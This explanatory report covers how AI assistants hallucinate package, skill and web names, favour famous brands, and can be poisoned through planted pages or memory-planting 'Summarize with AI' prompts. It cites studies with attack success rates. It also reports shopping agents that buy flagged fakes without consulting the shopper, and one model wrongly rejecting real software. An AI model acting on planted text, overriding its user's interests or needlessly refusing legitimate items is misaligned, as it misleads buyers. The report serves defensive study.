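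Attackers could not always exploit an answer that named the wrong account owner, because many of these answers pointed to accounts that other people already held. In 27 per cent of the answers about recent projects, the named owner did not exist, so an attacker could have registered the account.

In one set of tests with Cursor, a coding assistant that can run commands, 93.4 per cent of the addresses were correct when it searched the web first, compared with fewer than 1 per cent when it didn't. Although Cursor had a search tool, it skipped the search in about a third of cases, depending on the model it was running and how the user phrased the request.

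The researchers then registered one of the invented addresses and put test instructions there. All six coding assistants they tried downloaded the project in at least some of 20 trials, and they carried out the instructions in 20 to 65 per cent of the trials.

AI assistants get the names of skills wrong for a different reason. Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, to install 14 skills from its official marketplace, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose a name that nobody had registered. It often dropped a word from the requested name or built the wrong address from a skill's display title. The marketplace had the correct information, but the assistant misread the request or guessed.

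The paper's summary gives maximum rates of 85 per cent for repositories and 100 per cent for skills. Its detailed results show higher rates for repositories. In 53 of the 60 combinations of a recent project and a model, the model never gave the right owner.

None of these figures can be compared with the 5 per cent average for packages. Spracklen and Churilov asked thousands of varied programming questions, most of which the models could answer with packages well covered in their training data. Spira and colleagues asked for specific items that they expected to cause trouble, such as projects too new to be in the training data and skills with confusing names. They also counted an existing but incorrect owner as an error, whereas the package studies counted only names that did not exist. A maximum would also exceed the average even if everything else were the same.

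The high rates do apply to a situation security teams face. After a new attack, an analyst may ask for a detection tool released last week, and no model will have learned its address in training.

### Invented web addresses

Models invent web addresses in much the same way. *Phantom Squatting*, a June 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands to two inexpensive models from 2025. The prompts asked for things like a company's billing page or the address of its payment system.

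The models produced 2.1 million different addresses, of which 809,455 (about 37 per cent) did not exist. Security databases listed another 13,229 (0.61 per cent) as malicious.

Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses in the models, so the 37 per cent is not an estimate of what an ordinary user would see. Apostol's *Vulnerable AI Delivers Phishing Links for Query Prompts* reports a test by the security company Netcraft that used simple requests for the login pages of 50 brands. Even then, 34 per cent of the 131 website names the model suggested were wrong. The two percentages are close, but Netcraft counted wrong answers and Unit 42 counted addresses that did not exist.

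Randomness explains only a small part of Unit 42's result. When the models were set to almost always choose the most likely next piece of text, 34.6 per cent of the addresses did not exist, compared with 43.1 per cent at the most random setting. The most likely text is often wrong, and a wrong answer that a model gives consistently is more useful to an attacker than a rare one.

Unit 42 says that about 250,000 of the invented domains were available to register, but this conflicts with its other figures. Some 89 per cent of the nonexistent addresses were invented pages or subdomains under domains that already had an owner, which outsiders cannot register. Only about 87,630 addresses used a domain that nobody owned, and several addresses could share one domain, so there should be at most 87,630 or so available domains.

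The study also describes attackers using domains that its models had produced. In one case, the models generated an address resembling that of a postal service's online marketplace, and 23 days later someone registered the domain and put up a site to steal payment details. In another, someone registered the domain 51 days after the models generated it, and the site offered a malicious Android app in the name of a national postal service.

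These cases could be coincidences, though Unit 42 treats them as evidence that attackers are exploiting AI hallucinations. Criminals registered domains that combine a brand with a word like "login" or "app" long before LLMs existed, and a list this long will match some of their choices by chance. In another case, the attacker had registered a bank's lookalike domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The attacker in the marketplace case used an AI coding assistant to build the site, but this does not show where the domain name came from. No victim in these cases is known to have been sent to the site by an AI assistant.

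## What makes AI favour one vendor over another?

An assistant can recommend a real, working product for poor reasons. It compares products without having tried them, relying on what it learned in training and on the descriptions it reads while answering. Either source can bias its choice towards a vendor whose software is no better than the rest.

### How buyers use AI

Three companies that study business purchasing give very different estimates of how many buyers use AI. G2's *The Answer Economy* reports a March 2026 survey of 1,076 people who make or influence purchases at their companies. Of these, 71 per cent rely on AI chatbots somewhere in their software research. Gartner (2026) surveyed 645 business buyers and found that 45 per cent had used generative AI during a recent purchase. Forrester's *B2B Buyers Make Zero-Click Number One* puts the share who use AI in their buying process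 at 94 per cent, up from 89 per cent a year earlier.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the surveys asked. Gartner asked about one recent purchase, while Forrester counted any use of AI in the buying process. Timing matters too, since Gartner ran its survey in August and September 2025, and G2's figure rose from about 60 to 71 per cent in the seven months before March 2026. But Gartner and Forrester both surveyed buyers in 2025, so timing can't explain why their figures differ so much.

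All three companies profit from the conclusions they draw. G2, which runs a software review site that serves vendors, urges them in its report to collect more reviews. Gartner sells advice to sales leaders and concludes that sales staff still matter. Forrester sells research to marketers and tells them to make their companies more visible in AI answers. None of the surveys was specifically about security software.

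According to G2, a chatbot led 69 per cent of buyers to choose a different vendor from the one they had expected. Buyers also named chatbots more often than any other influence on their shortlists (54 per cent, against 43 per cent for review sites).

In the same survey, 64 per cent said they encounter AI inaccuracies at least a few times a month, yet 83 per cent felt more confident in their final choice. If both percentages cover everyone surveyed, at least 47 per cent of buyers gave both answers. Their confidence could be justified if they caught the mistakes, but the survey did not measure whether they chose well.

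G2 also asked what buyers do when a chatbot makes a mistake about a brand. Only 24 per cent look for feedback from other customers, although the report says most do. Another 22 per cent ask the AI to explain itself, 19 per cent try another AI tool or prompt, and 21 per cent favour the AI's recommendation anyway. In Gartner's survey, 69 per cent preferred to check AI output with sales staff, who have a stake in the answer.

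In the small user study *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), participants chose antivirus software with help from a chatbot that gave faulty advice. One participant called its suggestion to use several antivirus programs "a smart move". Another distrusted the suggestion because it contradicted what they had been told before.

### How a model weighs what it reads

Suppose someone at the hospital asks an assistant for the best software to watch its laptops and servers for signs of an attack. An assistant with web search runs one or more queries, then writes an answer from the pages it finds and its training. A product can miss out on a recommendation at the search stage or when the assistant compares products.

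Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, found that a brand can do poorly in the search step but well in the recommendation step. They built a simple search tool that ranked ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand and nine from invented brands, by how closely their descriptions matched the request. The known brand ranked near the bottom, with an average position of 8.5 out of 10. The model never recommended it when given only the top five descriptions, but recommended only that brand when given all ten. Commercial search systems are more elaborate, so these exact results may not carry over.

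When an AI model compares products, it works only from text. A product description may include claims that the product detects 99 per cent of attacks, that half of the largest banks use it, or that an independent laboratory ranked it first. The model cannot distinguish false claims of this kind from true ones unless it looks for the original test or customer list.

### Claims of authority and popularity

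*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how far such claims can shift a choice. Models had to pick the best research paper, shopping item or job candidate from a short list. The best option was only slightly better than the others. In the shopping task, for example, it met every requirement, while each alternative missed one.

The researchers then added a claim to one of the worse options without improving the option itself. For a paper, the claim might be that its authors worked at Google DeepMind or MIT, or that its code had 12,000 GitHub stars (a public count of users who have bookmarked a project). For a shopping item, it might be a false brand or a claim of high sales. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

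| Model | Paper: prestigious affiliation | Paper: GitHub stars | Shopping: false brand | Shopping: high sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.5 | 25.5 | 10.0 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.0 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.0 | 16.0 | 5.5 | 18.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the largest loss. It chose the best paper 95 per cent of the time before the researchers added an affiliation to a worse one, and 57 per cent afterwards. The losses in the table are the differences between the reported scores. For Gemini 3 Pro, the study gives smaller losses of 32.5 points for affiliation and 24.5 for high sales, which do not match those scores.

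The smaller drops in accuracy may be partly noise. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the unaltered paper task varied from 85 to 95 per cent between tests, so a drop of five or ten points is weak evidence, though the larger drops are harder to dismiss.

Plain boasting had little effect. When Tang and colleagues rewrote a weaker paper to present it as an unprecedented breakthrough, no model's accuracy changed by more than four points. The models responded more to claims that resembled evidence, such as an affiliation or user count. These can be useful when real, but anyone can type a false one into a description.

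The effect of a false endorsement also depended on how far ahead the best option was. In the hiring task, a false endorsement lowered GPT-4o's score by 11.5 points when the best candidate was ahead on one of three criteria, but did not lower it when the best candidate was ahead on two. Products on a security team's shortlist are likely to be fairly close in quality, which is where these claims had the most influence.

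Warning the model reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. When told to guard against bias and prioritise quality, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points to affiliation claims instead of 10, and 8.5 points to sales claims instead of 19.5. Tang and colleagues reported this test only for GPT-4o, an old model that was among the less affected in most of their tests.

### Famous brands and invented evidence

A brand's name can influence a model even when the product description makes no special claim about the brand. In their main experiments, Chu and Hou gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of one known skincare brand and nine invented ones. When all ten products had the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the models recommended the known brand in all 670 trials.

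The known brand's advantage was much weaker when the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications overall, the models chose the known brand less than 5 per cent of the time. Even the smallest rating increase that Chu and Hou tested raised the invented brand's success rate from 6 to 64 per cent. They estimate that a rating 0.075 stars higher would be enough for it to win half the time.

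That estimate is an average across three models that differed widely. When the invented brand had the smallest rating advantage tested, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92 per cent of the time and Gemini 83 per cent, but Claude only 22 per cent. A larger rating advantage raised Claude's figure to at most about 43 per cent, so it still usually chose the known brand when only the rating differed.

Chu and Hou also calculated how much each factor contributed to the models' rankings. Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 per cent of the variation, position in the list 6.5 per cent, and brand 1.2 per cent. The brand figure is low because it includes very good and very bad products, for which the name made almost no difference. But among products with middling specifications, the known brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for the invented brands.

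If a small difference in quality can overcome a famous name, a false claim of higher quality might too. To test this, the researchers kept the specifications equal and added persuasive text to one invented brand's description. Without that text, an invented brand won about 4 per cent of the time. With a fabricated clinical trial that included a sample size and a statistical result, it won 55 per cent of the time with Claude, 69 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 99 per cent with Gemini.

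Chu and Hou estimate that the fabricated evidence was worth as much as an extra 0.17 rating points or a 15 per cent price cut. Claims of scarcity, such as limited stock, worked on Claude and Gemini no more than 1 per cent of the time. More aggressive evidence claims lowered the invented brand's success rate to 9 per cent with Claude, but raised it to 93 per cent with GPT-4o-mini and 100 per cent with Gemini.

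Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web content so that AI systems select and recommend it. Much of it is ordinary marketing, though an outsider can also plant text to deceive an assistant. In one set of experiments, when a single invented brand used fabricated evidence, the known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100 to about 20 per cent. When all nine invented brands used it, the known brand's share recovered to 94 per cent, because the evidence no longer set any of them apart.

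Brands that kept a plain description while a competitor used the tactic did worst. Excluding the known brand, they received no recommendations in 1,414 trials. If this happened with security products, AI could leave out a small vendor that described its software honestly.

Whether the same would happen with security software is uncertain. Chu and Hou chose skincare because customers cannot judge it before buying and so depend on reputation. Security software is partly similar, since a hospital may not learn how well a product stops intruders until someone tries to break in. But security software also has detailed specifications, and buyers can run trials. A model with access to the specifications and trial results would have real differences to compare.

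The researchers repeated the equal-specification and small-advantage tests with USB cables and AA batteries. The known brand again won every time when specifications were equal, and invented brands took 56 per cent of the wins when they had the smallest rating advantage. The researchers did not test fabricated evidence on these products, but they suspect it would have less influence where specifications are easier to check.

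### What live assistants recommend

Laboratory tests control what a model reads, but buyers use live services whose answers can change from day to day. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 shopping questions written by real people to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. They asked each service every question three times in September 2026.

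ChatGPT used wording that expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79 per cent of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7 per cent and AI Overviews in 2 per cent. ChatGPT also called a product the best in 73 per cent of these answers, compared with 43 per cent for Gemini and 48 per cent for AI Overviews.

ChatGPT was the least consistent of the three, despite its more decisive tone. The researchers compared two answers to the same question by dividing the number of products that appeared in both by the number of different products across the two. The average was 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.29 for Gemini and 0.42 for AI Overviews. If each answer listed five products, two ChatGPT answers would share one or two of them, and two AI Overviews would share about three. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14"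 as different products.

The assistants also cited different websites. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4 per cent of their cited sites on average, and in 77 per cent of comparisons they shared none. G2 reports that buyers trust a description more when several chatbots agree on it, but this agreement may be less reassuring than it seems, because the models may have learned the same famous names.

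In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) examined how much a brand's popularity matters on live AI services. They collected 19,200 answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity to 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty in Italy. They measured popularity by how often Italians searched for a brand's name on Google.

Brands in the most popular fifth appeared in the answers 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. Web search barely changed the advantage of being popular. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred with web search off, and 0.89 more with it on.

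A model may favour famous brands partly because it generates their names before it searches. In the travel questions, 45 per cent of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, compared with 7 per cent of the least popular. The gap was much smaller for insurance, at 8 and 1 per cent.

Popular brands may also suit more people, so these figures don't prove that the models are biased. Monaco and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which four models ranked five real product pages. They replaced the brand and product names on one page with invented ones but kept its facts the same. The page's average rank fell by 0.44 places, from 3.21 to 3.65.

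This effect is small compared with the known brand's complete dominance in Chu and Hou's first test, which makes sense because the real pages described different products and so gave the models more than a name to compare. Greater fame made no clear difference here either. A page ranked about equally well under a very popular brand and a less popular one, but lower under an invented one. The models seem to have ranked pages lower for having unfamiliar brand names, which would put a new security company at a disadvantage until models learn about it.

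Monaco and colleagues also rewrote the page to improve its structure, fluency or authoritative tone without changing any facts. This raised its rank by only 0.02 places, which could be chance. Together with Chu and Hou's results, this suggests that a vendor gains little from better wording and much more from new claims, which may be false.

Asking a more specific question may reduce AI's bias towards popular brands. Monaco and colleagues sometimes began a question with three sentences about the buyer's circumstances, experience and attitude to price. With one description, of a buyer on a tight budget, the link between a brand's popularity and how often AI mentioned it was about a fifth weaker. A security team might benefit similarly from listing its requirements, but nobody has tested this on software.

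Both audits have gaps that matter for business buyers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected questions about software but tested only those about physical products. They also found that a company's chatbot and its API, the connection software developers use, cited largely different websites for the same question. The average overlap was 12 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for Gemini. Chu and Hou ran their tests through APIs, as did Monaco and colleagues, so chatbot users may see different recommendations.

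### Evidence from security decisions

There appears to be no published test of whether AI favours particular security vendors. The evidence for brand, authority and popularity bias comes from studies of consumer goods, research papers and job applications, so applying it to security procurement is an extrapolation.

The closest security experiment tested how models choose defences, such as multi-factor authentication, rather than vendors. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, gave models seven attack scenarios, including ransomware and the theft of payment cards. Each scenario mapped the steps an attacker could take and the defences that might block each step. The models chose a set of defences within a budget, then rated sets produced by other models or by simple rules.

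For comparison, the researchers used a mathematical solver that minimised the attacker's chance of success. The solver calculates this by multiplying the chances of success at each step along a route, then taking the highest result of any route. If the easiest route has two steps that each succeed half the time, the attacker's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The models could tell good defences from poor ones when they did not know who had chosen them. On a scale of 1 to 6, they rated the solver's choices 4.82 on average and deliberately poor choices 1.76. But their ratings followed the calculated risk less closely as the scenarios became more complex. A correlation of −1 would mean that the ratings ranked the defences in exactly the right order. The correlation was −0.87 in the simplest scenario and −0.27 in the largest.

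Labels also changed the ratings. When Malacaria and Zhang called a poor set of defences "optimal", the models rated it much higher, sometimes above strong sets. A vendor that calls its product the leading or most complete solution might get a similar effect, although Tang and colleagues found that plain boasting did little to help research papers.

In one version of the test, the models preferred a well-known defence to one that fitted the scenario better. For the payment-card scenario, they gave the highest scores to a set that included point-to-point encryption, a widely recommended defence against card theft that did not best cover the attack routes on this map. This preference may have been reasonable in practice, because the solver's answer depends on assumed figures for how well each defence works. But as in the brand results, the models relied more on general knowledge than on the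 facts they were given.

Malacaria and Zhang recommend hiding names and avoiding suggestive wording when asking a model to judge security options. A team comparing vendors could replace the vendors' names with letters and delete superlatives. This may not fully hide a famous product. When Monaco and colleagues removed every name from the page, models still guessed the brand correctly in 38 per cent of cases. That figure is probably an upper limit, since the researchers asked the models to guess.

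*Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2024) found that when GPT and Llama models described real security products, they often left out facts that bear on whether a vendor deserves trust, such as whether outsiders can inspect its code and how it has handled past breaches. They discussed the password manager LastPass and the login provider Okta without mentioning either company's known security incidents. The researchers suspect that some of the models' errors came from unverified marketing claims and blog posts in their training data. Newer models that search the web may do better, but a buyer who has never heard of a breach can't tell from the answer that it is missing.

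## How can outsiders plant a recommendation?

Recommendation poisoning means planting text for an AI assistant to read so that it later favours a chosen product or site. The outsider can plant the text on a web page that the assistant retrieves while answering, or in its memory, the notes it keeps about its user. Neither method requires access to the model or to the buyer's computer.

### How planted text reaches the model

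Suppose the hospital's IT manager asks an assistant with web search to recommend a password manager. The search returns a list of results, each with a title, an address, a short extract and often the text of the page. Anyone can publish a web page, and if it ranks high enough, it can influence the answer. The same page may affect everyone who asks a similar question.

Outsiders can also plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many assistants save facts about their users between conversations, such as a preference for short answers. In February 2026, Microsoft described how companies add their own entries to this memory. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog that opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

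If the assistant complies, it treats the instruction as the reader's own preference. The saved entry can influence the answer when the reader asks for a vendor comparison weeks later, perhaps having forgotten the button. A planted entry can also come from hidden instructions in a document or email that the assistant processes, or from a prompt that someone persuades the reader to paste in.

A planted memory affects only one person's assistant, but it can influence many later conversations, even when the assistant never visits the company's website.

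### Where marketing becomes deception

Generative engine optimisation often begins harmlessly. A vendor that clearly lists the log formats its product can read helps an assistant describe the product correctly. The vendor might then publish a guide to the best log tools and put its own product first. A person who opens the guide can see who wrote it, but someone who reads only the assistant's answer may not know that the ranking came from the vendor.

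Vendors can go further and use plainly deceptive marketing, by publishing reviews under other names or inventing test results like the fabricated trials that worked so well in Chu and Hou's experiments. The memory buttons are also deceptive, even if everything the company says about itself is true, because they give an instruction in the user's name without the user's knowledge.

Ordinary businesses plant these recommendations. Every case Microsoft found involved a real company, not a hacker or scammer. Free tools exist for building the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way to get websites cited more often in AI answers.

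Planting a false claim on the web can be easy too. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, recalls a BBC journalist who showed this by inventing a claim that he was a renowned hot-dog-eating champion and getting ChatGPT to repeat it to other users.

### How often planted pages work

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), Chen, Ren and colleagues measured how often planted pages change what an assistant recommends. They wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer IT. The IT questions covered antivirus software, password managers, encrypted storage and VPNs (services that encrypt an internet connection). For each question, the researchers made up a brand and created pages to promote it.

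They then gave 13 models a search tool that returned real Google results, with planted material in place of the top result or the top three. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended the made-up brand. Without planted material, no model recommended a made-up brand in any of 572 runs.

The table shows how often each kind of attack succeeded, averaged across the 13 models.

| What the researchers planted | All questions | Consumer IT |
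|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI, hidden in the page's code | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| False facts, hidden in the page's code | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| A false extract in the search results, with a neutral page behind it | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| One source that appears authoritative | 14.2% | 23.8% |
| Three sources that appear to agree independently | 24.8% | 38.5% |
| Three sources, with later ones citing earlier ones | 37.2% | 65.7% |

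The models almost always ignored hidden orders but often accepted false evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to recognise and refuse suspicious instructions, but a fake review contains no instructions, only a reason to recommend the product. The same susceptibility to apparent authority and popularity distorts choices between real vendors.

Several planted sources worked better than one, provided that they looked different. With Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 39 per cent with one source from a set that appeared to agree independently, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Repeating a single authoritative source made little difference. One person can write three agreeing websites that a buyer might take as an independent check.

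Which model the assistant used mattered more than the subject of the question or the kind of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended a made-up brand in 264 attacks. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 per cent of attacks, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12.5 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 per cent. Choosing a company's larger model is not a dependable defence, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is larger than Flash, still recommended a made-up brand in 21.2 per cent.

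The two best models seem to have resisted the planted pages in different ways. Claude Sonnet often detected signs of coordination among them and based its answer on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini rarely searched more than once, and the researchers suspect that it relied on information from its training.

A model's prior knowledge is less useful for new products, which may explain the results of a smaller test on agent skills. When three planted sources promoted a nonexistent skill, GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet in none. But Claude was too suspicious of real software. It rejected the real assistant OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe in eight of ten questions asked with no planted pages.

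As a defence, Chen and colleagues added a prompt telling three of the more vulnerable models to examine their sources, look for independent confirmation and treat web content as potentially hostile. The share of attacks that got the model to endorse a made-up brand fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 for MiniMax-M2.7.

The software around a model can also change the result. When the researchers ran the three models inside OpenClaw with nearly default settings, DeepSeek and MiniMax became more resistant. Gemini became slightly less resistant overall, and the success rate of attacks using one authoritative source against it rose by 31.8 percentage points. A model that resists attacks well in one product may therefore do worse in another.

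Asking a model to assess its own answer is a poor safeguard. On the IT questions, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini rate the credibility of answers from 0 to 1 without telling it which attacks had succeeded. It gave answers that endorsed a made-up brand 0.30 on average, while the models that had written those answers rated them 0.61.

The success rates assume that the attacker's page is already in the top search results. A new page on the open web has a lower chance of success, because some attackers will fail to get their page that high. GPT-5.4-mini was one of the models tested, but it also generated the planted text and judged the answers, which could have favoured it. When Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a sample of the text, at most one of GPT-5.4-mini's 308 results changed.

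Planted claims can still fool newer models. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes a test in which nine models shopped for Christmas presents. One of the ten listings for each present was a fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the others. Claude Opus never bought the fake, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it 16 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 22 per cent. The smaller models bought it more often, 39 to 60 per cent of the time.

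The models in that test flagged a deal as suspicious 315 times, and in 137 of those cases they bought the fake anyway. They never checked with the shopper about the deals they flagged. The test had one author and did not involve security products, but it suggests that an AI agent with permission to buy software may flag a warning sign and still make the purchase.

### Who is planting memories

Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 different memory-planting prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. Some were meant to make the assistant remember a website as a source to cite. The most aggressive were meant to make it store a whole sales pitch, including a list of product features.

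One of the companies was reportedly a security vendor, which Microsoft did not name. Its link contained instructions for the assistant to summarise a document, including the most important evaluation criteria, and to remember the vendor as an authority on the subject. A buyer who clicked it could end up with a biased assistant and a list of criteria written by one of the competing vendors.

Microsoft counted attempts, but its figures do not show how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft reports that how well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and that several methods no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. The count could be too low, because it came from email traffic and many of these buttons are on websites.

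Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant to explain any suspicious recommendation and give references. The answer may reveal a planted instruction, but Chen and colleagues' results on self-assessment are a reason not to rely on it. Microsoft also recommends opening the list of saved memories, which most assistants provide, and deleting any entry the user does not remember creating. This lets users check the stored text directly, but it cannot reveal a planted web page.

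### Fake downloads in chatbot answers

In May 2026, Microsoft described a campaign that used fake download sites for well-known system utilities. The utilities included CrystalDiskInfo, which checks disk health, and HWMonitor, which shows a computer's temperatures and voltages. Microsoft linked more than 150 malicious domains to the campaign.

A victim who clicked the download button received a compressed folder containing the real utility and a malicious file. Starting the utility also loaded the malicious file, which silently installed ScreenConnect, a legitimate program that IT departments use to control computers remotely. The attackers used this access to mine cryptocurrency, pausing when the owner was using the computer heavily, but they could also have used it to steal data or install ransomware.

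Most of the evidence concerns ordinary search engines, which the attackers manipulated to make their sites rank highly. The link to chatbots is less certain. In April, Microsoft saw reports that people had asked chatbots where to download software and received links to the attackers' sites. It then looked up the sites on VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files and addresses, and found traffic data that listed chatbot conversations as a possible source of visitors.

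Microsoft inferred the connection partly from referral data and does not report how many victims came from a chatbot. It also does not show that the attackers set out to manipulate AI. A chatbot that searches the web could have picked up the fake sites because they already ranked well in search results.

The campaign targeted PC enthusiasts, who are more likely to own the powerful graphics cards that make mining profitable. No security team is known to have been a target. But an analyst who needs a disk utility during an investigation could ask a chatbot the same question, and the fake would be hard to notice because the real program opens as expected.

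### Risky shops in chatbot answers

A test published in November 2026 gives some idea of how often chatbots show people unsafe websites. Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, ran it with Gauge, which analyses AI search. According to Clubic's *Chatbots IA*, in September they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five shopping questions about 151 brands selling products such as clothing, cosmetics and furniture.

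About 9 per cent of the 6,795 answers included a site that Podqi classed as risky. The rate was 4 per cent for Gemini, 8 per cent for ChatGPT and 15 per cent for Perplexity. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57 per cent (about 5 per cent of all answers) presented it as a place to shop, 34 per cent listed it without comment and 9 per cent warned about it.

unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports that 351 of the 718 risky domains were suspected fakes and the other 367 were dead. A dead site cannot be used for fraud until somebody registers its address again, much as an invented package name is harmless until an attacker registers it.

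Podqi has a commercial interest in the result. Infobae's *Los chatbots de IA recomendaron tiendas falsas* (2026) notes that one of the brands tested, Madhappy, is a client. Podqi also wrote the questions and chose the brands, including streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, so the 9 per cent figure is not an estimate for everyday shopping. Another company, Searchable, ran a larger test, asking more than 72,000 questions about British retailers. About one in 15 answers containing web addresses pointed to a dead link, a copy or the wrong business.

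In Podqi's test, how often chatbots included a risky site depended on the kind of question. When asked for a brand's regional websites, they did so in 16 per cent of answers, including some about brands that had no regional shops. Large brands were affected about half as often as small ones. Chatbots may be more likely to pick up a fake when there are few genuine pages to find.

Something similar happened with the retailer Russell & Bromley, which lost its official website after another company took over the business in 2026. Futurism reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found ChatGPT recommending cloned versions of the shop. OpenAI later said it had removed them from its search index. Security companies also buy one another and retire old websites, so a customer looking for an update to a discontinued product could face the same danger, although neither test covered this.

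Neither Podqi's results nor the cloned shops prove that anyone planted a recommendation. Criminals also make fake shops to deceive people who use ordinary search engines, and a chatbot may just repeat what those search engines return.

### Malicious pages on a chatbot's own website

Some attacks that appear to involve AI advice do not depend on a model recommending anything. ChatGPT users can publish customised versions of the chatbot, called custom GPTs, on chatgpt.com. In September 2026, attackers published one named "Plus 5.6", which looked like an official model. Help Net Security's *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (2026) explains that the attackers bought Google adverts to bring people to it.

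The custom GPT told visitors that the service was unavailable and sent them to a "backup" site. A fake human-verification test there instructed them to paste a command into their computer. The command installed a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control the machine.

The security company Huntress dealt with at least 40 incidents connected to the backup site, but confirmed that only two came through a custom GPT. OpenAI removed the page after Huntress reported it, and according to ConsumerAffairs, researchers found a replacement two days later.

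The victims had searched for ChatGPT, clicked an advert and reached a page an attacker had set up. A model better at judging sources would not have protected them, because ChatGPT had not picked the page for them from a web search. Checking the web address would not have helped at first either, because the address, chatgpt.com, was genuine.

Attackers have also planted recommendations in shared chatbot conversations. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes a Mac user who searched for a way to free disk space and found attackers' conversations with chatbots on the ChatGPT and Grok websites. The attackers had steered the chatbots into giving harmful instructions, then published the conversations with the sites' sharing feature.

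Securonix reports an attack of this kind in which a malicious advert led people to a page on claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's assistant Claude, and delivered a remote access trojan to 29 organisations. The page had 7,100 views before Anthropic removed it.

None of these reports documents an organisation that bought a security product because an AI recommended it and then suffered harm. Microsoft illustrates the danger with a fictional story, in which a finance chief commits millions to an invented vendor on the advice of an assistant with a planted memory. A real case could easily go unnoticed, because the buyer would have to realise that the product had failed, remember that an AI had suggested it, and then find the web page or memory entry behind the suggestion.

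## Do security analysts notice when the AI is wrong?

Analysts often miss an attack that an AI has labelled harmless. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of a Microsoft product that sorts suspicious emails. The trial also found large benefits from using the product.

### How the phishing trial worked

When employees report a suspicious email, someone in the SOC has to decide whether it is an attack. Most reported emails are harmless. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent labels each one malicious or not malicious and adds a short explanation. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested it with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft, whom he assigned at random to three groups:

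- 52 analysts worked without AI and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 "aware" analysts saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the flagged emails first.
- 59 "blind" analysts got the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI was involved.

Each analyst judged 25 emails from a collection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had found 11 of the 93 to be malicious. For each email, the analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the full text, a list of links and pictures of the linked pages. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email.

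The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. To create a false "not malicious" verdict, he changed the label on a malicious email and attached an explanation the agent had written for a harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also planted false "malicious" verdicts on harmless emails.

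Each set of 25 emails contained two planted errors, one harmless email that the agent had flagged and one attack that it had cleared. The agent had judged the other 23 correctly, flagging four attacks and clearing 19 harmless emails. It therefore caught four of the five attacks, which Bono says is close to its performance in Microsoft's own large-scale tests. He told the aware group that about 80 per cent of "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of the emails they saw.

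### Faster work and fewer false alarms

Analysts without AI found 79 per cent of the malicious emails, but only 42 per cent of the emails they called malicious actually were.

Bono compared this with the product's current workflow, in which analysts review only the emails the agent flags and the software closes the rest. No analyst in the trial used this workflow, so he calculated its results by combining the aware group's answers on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

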